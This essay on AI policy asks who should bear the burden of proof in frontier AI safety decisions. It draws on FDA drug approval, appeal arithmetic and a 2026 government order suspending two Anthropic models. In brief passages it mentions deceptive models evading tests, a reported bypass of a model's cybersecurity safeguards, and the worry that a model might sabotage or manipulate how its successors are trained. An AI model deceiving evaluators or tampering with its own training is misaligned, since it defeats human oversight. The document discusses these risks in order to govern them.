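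A good safety case is of little use if the person approving the release doesn't understand it, and AI tools can now produce a convincing case that no human has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers sign a statement that they understand the case well enough to decide, and pass tests that support it. They would have to explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen if circumstances changed, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrived. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

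In the proposal's main trial, a fictional robotics company wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Applying the method led the researchers to change both the planned system and the argument for its safety. They also wrote tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass would make better decisions.

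## Who should bear the burden of proof, and should the standard vary with the decision?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that the model is safe and hold it back if the argument fails. Most software companies in the United States work under the opposite rule. They can sell a product without prior approval, and a regulator or an injured customer has to show that something is wrong with it.

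### The case for making developers prove safety

Suppose a developer may release a model unless outside evaluators find something alarming in the few weeks they have with it. People who want to put the burden of proof on the developer object that this rule treats a failure to find danger as proof of safety. The evaluators may have missed a danger because they lacked time or access.

The developer is usually better placed to produce the evidence. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer knows more about its models, and sooner, and that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even if the law requires it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They think regulators are better at judging a developer's precautions than at writing detailed rules.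 This suits an arrangement where the developer makes its case and the regulator examines it.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible hazard by email, because an opposing lawyer could show the email to a jury. If the government has to prove danger, a developer that never ran a test has no incriminating result to hand over, whereas the missing test counts against a developer that has to prove safety.

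However, a developer with the burden of proof has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass, and it may avoid admitting bad news. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Someone outside the developer therefore has to check the evidence, whoever produces it.

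Other dangerous industries already place the burden of proof on the developer. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, note that the designer of an American nuclear reactor must show that it would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They want regulators to set similar limits for AI, and suggest 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk as an illustration. Reactor engineers can estimate their figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for the parts of a language model.

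That gap leads to the most common objection, which is that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so requiring one beyond reasonable doubt would amount to a ban on advanced AI. This is a good argument for a lower standard, but a weak one against placing the burden of proof on developers, since they could still bear it at that lower standard. Some critics would prefer a "burden of evidence", under which a company reports how much red-teaming it did and what it found, but a company could meet that burden by accurately reporting a weak test.

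A fixed set of required tests could also become the definition of safety. Developers would then have little reason to do more, even if the tests were bad at catching deceptive models. Regulators could reduce this risk by accepting other kinds of evidence, for example about how the developer trained the model.

### The case for making the government prove danger

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares AI models to speech. American law generally lets people publish first and punishes fraud or defamation afterwards. Castro also argues that government review is too slow, since safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years and AI developers replace their models within months. The paper adds that officials could use the power to refuse permission against companies they dislike, and that foreign developers would carry on, with anyone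 able to download the models they made public.

The comparison with speech is reasonable for a model that answers questions, but much less so for an agent that can break into a server. Punishment after the event works only if the offender can pay for the damage, and no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed a million people. The danger of political favouritism is a stronger objection.

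American law assigns the burden of proof differently for drugs and dietary supplements. A company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. For supplements, a 1994 law put the burden on the government. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, the supplement in Judge Rakoff's case, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004. When a manufacturer sued, an appeals court upheld the ban under the preponderance of the evidence standard. Despite this low standard, the process took seven years, and ephedra stayed on sale throughout because supplements are allowed by default.

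### Drug approval

Some Trump administration officials spoke in 2026 of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the executive order the president signed in June rules out mandatory licensing. Castro reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted advanced models to be "proven safe" before release.

Drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938. At first, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a set period, usually 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress required makers to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug works. It also reversed the default, so that a company could sell a new drug only once the FDA had approved it.

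"Substantial evidence" means adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials. If each trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to work, it will pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. (That is an error rate, not the probability that an approved drug is useless.)

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the FDA's system for drugs approval regulation, because the government requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may sell. The regulator demands more evidence than companies would need to launch a product themselves, so they test more. They also have a reason to behave well, because they will need the regulator's approval for future drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this system with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as a normal expense.

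The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what a company has to prove. A drug maker has to show that an effect is present, which a good trial can do, while an AI developer would have to show that a capability is absent or that its safeguards will hold. The FDA doesn't require proof that a drug is harmless, so requiring an AI model to be literally "proven safe" would be a stricter test than any drug has to pass. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and officials weigh that possibility against the drug's benefits.

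Carpenter and Ezell describe further differences:

- The pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, but users can retrain a model or give it new tools, and it's unclear when it becomes a new product.
- Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined.
- A failed drug sits on a shelf. An unreleased model can do damage if somebody steals it.
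- It's hard to develop and sell a medicine secretly, whereas a regulator might not know that a new model exists. Large training runs may still be noticeable because they need so much computing power.

They present these as problems that better tests and institutions might solve. They also report that five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do. A regulator that allowed a model's release on condition that its developer finish the uplift trial afterwards might also wait a long time for the results.

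Critics of the FDA also say it has kept good medicines from patients for too long. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a scandal, while the people who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Some people therefore prefer aviation as an example for AI regulation, since few passengers complain that aircraft safety standards are too strict. But excessive caution about aircraft mostly costs money, and if a delayed AI model would have saved lives, its regulator faces a dilemma closer to the FDA's.

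### Waiting for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his explanation. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

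Casper and colleagues respond to this and similar appeals for "evidence-based" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued more narrowly that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

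Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, because developers choose what to disclose and researchers neglect harms that are difficult to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded, and by the arithmetic behind the rule of three, nine successes can't exclude a failure rate as high as 28 percent. The tobacco industry spent decades asking for more proof. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had business interests that their article didn't disclose, which is a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't refute it.

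They mainly argue that the right standard depends on the kind of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with a model, and thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register models, report risk assessments and disclose serious incidents. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce more of it.

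This removes much of the disagreement with Bommasani's group, since registering a model commits a government to very little. Casper and colleagues call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible beside the risks, which is plausible for registration but less so for an independent assessment of every leading model. California later followed roughly this route with SB 53, which the committee called a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. But process rules don't settle what to do with a model that does badly in the tests.

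The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution more generally. He argues that if a government must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, it can't allow a risky technology, but it can't ban one either, because a ban may cause serious harm too. Carpenter and Ezell cite his related warning that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response. *Radical Optionality* adds that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, since it starts from ignorance of the risks, and proposes that governments build their ability to act quickly instead.

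Sunstein's point defeats a rule that counts only one kind of error, but Kaplan's formula counts both without treating them as equal. The International AI Safety Report, which the California committee quotes, warns that early measures may prove unnecessary, but that waiting could make later ones impossible. Where that is true, caution is a sensible default until there is better evidence, because a government can lift a needless restriction but can't always reverse the harm from waiting.

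### When rivals carry on

Anthropic dropped its old rule partly on the grounds that a company that holds itself to a high standard may fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. How far this is true depends on the danger. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that provides it, so a careful company's restraint achieves little if a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker filters. Accidents are different because each company adds its own risk. If two companies each have a 2 percent chance of losing control of a model, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is about 4 percent. If one stops, the chance falls to 2 percent, unless its rival takes more risks as a result.

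GovAI accepts that the competition problem is real but raises several objections to Anthropic's response:

- A pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would have less effect.
- Other companies copied Anthropic's first policy and may now copy the weaker one.
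- Anthropic could have kept some cheaper promises whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for safety work.
- If only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have been pushing harder for it. (GovAI wrote this in March 2026, before Anthropic put forward its draft bill.)

GovAI, however, thinks an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that the company would break. The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote had always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

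The competition argument is about the downsides of holding a model back and is not evidence of whether the model is dangerous. A developer persuaded by it should report the same probability of danger as before and admit that it is releasing the model because of its rivals. The argument is also a better reason to pass a law that binds every developer than to let each one lower its standards.

### Matching the standard to the decision

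Kaplan's rule implies that the standard should vary with the decision, because the consequences of error differ. The table gives rough judgements. "Safety" here means that the step is acceptably safe with the safeguards in place.

| Decision | Cost of needless caution | Can the developer undo a wrong decision to go ahead? | Standard that the costs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | Days or weeks of delay | Usually, by testing later | Reasonable suspicion of danger is enough to require it |
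| Added safeguards | Blocked requests, extra computing | Yes, by adding them later | Clear and convincing proof of safety to go without them |
| Internal use | Slower research | Mostly, unless the model is stolen or tampers with other systems | Clear and convincing proof of safety, and more if sabotage is the worry |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Lost sales and lost benefits to users | Access within hours, but not harm already done | Proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt where misuse could kill many people |
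| Release of the weights | Lost research and cheaper products | No | Stricter than the criminal standard |

A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a false alarm means a needless three-month delay, and a false clearance is 100 times as bad. If a model has a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, its developer should hold it back on the existing evidence. A test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate would clear most safe models for release, and it is worth running if it takes less than about a month. If the chance of danger is only 0.1 percent, the same test is worth running only if it takes less than about three days.

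A developer should have to justify leaving off a safeguard such as a filter, because a filter does little harm and is easy to relax later. It can still inconvenience users, and Anthropic admitted that many users found the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model too broad.

A company's own staff are unlikely to build a pathogen, so a model with dangerous biology skills may be fit for internal use well before it is fit for the public, provided that thieves can't get at it. A model that might commit sabotage may instead be fit for public use before internal use, because inside the company it may have access to code and training systems that customers never see. GovAI describes Anthropic's concern that such a model could manipulate how its successors are trained. The company could switch the model off, but it might not know which later models it had affected.

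Developers can release a model in stages, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release as possible responses to different levels of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that developers would do this more often if they had to prove safety. But a limited release doesn't always justify a lower standard of proof. Suppose a full release would be acceptable if the chance that the model is dangerous were at most 1 percent. If a trial with vetted customers cuts the possible harm to a tenth and keeps a fifth of the benefits, the maximum acceptable chance doubles to 2 percent. If the trial keeps only a twentieth of the benefits, the maximum falls to half a percent.

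Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall them. Users can strip out the safeguards and train the model further, so the developer has to show that the model is safe without those safeguards. The evidence must also hold for years, because people will keep finding better tools to use with the model. A developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still publish them later, so it should be slow to publish them.

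### A government order to stop

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. According to CyberScoop, the order came after Amazon reported a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

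Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. The company said that applying this standard to every model would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and the government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders could not tell because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the likely basis was a 2018 export law that lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

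*'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against the government over the restriction on 24 June, but negotiation settled the dispute first. Under the terms described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The order had lasted 18 days, without any public finding on whether the models were dangerous.

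An order suspending a released model is easy to lift, which is a reason to allow it on incomplete evidence, but it is more disruptive than a delayed launch because customers already rely on the product. In similar emergencies, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but only if a sworn statement gives specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally expires within 14 days, with one extension for good cause. The government could likewise be allowed to suspend an AI model briefly, even if the probability of danger were well below half. It should have to present its evidence to someone independent before extending the suspension for months.

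Under a preponderance standard, the government could not obtain that longer order against a model that is 30 percent likely to be dangerous, even though no careful developer should release such a model. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to make a case for safety. The government would then have to prove only that the developer's case was inadequate, for instance because its tests had no positive control. A judge can decide that question, which concerns documents and methods, more easily than whether someone will misuse a model.

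### Who decides, and who may appeal

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval but thought the June order was in some ways worse. It argues that under a formal system, Congress would define the regulator's powers, and officials would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to hold private talks with the White House. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

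Appeals can protect the public as well as the company, depending on who may bring them. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill for a new federal agency that would issue permits for advanced AI. Randomly selected judges would decide each application, and a developer that lost could appeal and then go to court. One critic, who supported much of the bill, objected that repeated appeals make sense when the main fear is punishing the innocent, but here it is approving a dangerous model.

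The arithmetic supports this complaint. Suppose a panel decides correctly on 90 percent of safe models and 90 percent of dangerous ones, and a second, equally accurate panel independently reconsiders every refusal.

| | Safe models wrongly refused | Dangerous models wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10% | 10% |
| One appeal against refusal | 1% | 19% |
| Two appeals against refusal | 0.1% | 27% |

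Each appeal is another chance for a dangerous model to be cleared by mistake. If half of the models are dangerous and a false clearance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a single appeal raises the expected harm from errors by about 74 percent.

Abolishing appeals would leave developers exposed to the kind of treatment Anthropic complained of. A better remedy is to let someone, such as a public advocate with access to the confidential evidence, appeal against approvals too. If the second panel reviewed every decision and its ruling were final, both error rates would return to 10 percent. The agency could also keep the model off the market during an appeal and require the developer to identify a specific mistake in the first decision, so that the developer couldn't win merely by asking a different panel.
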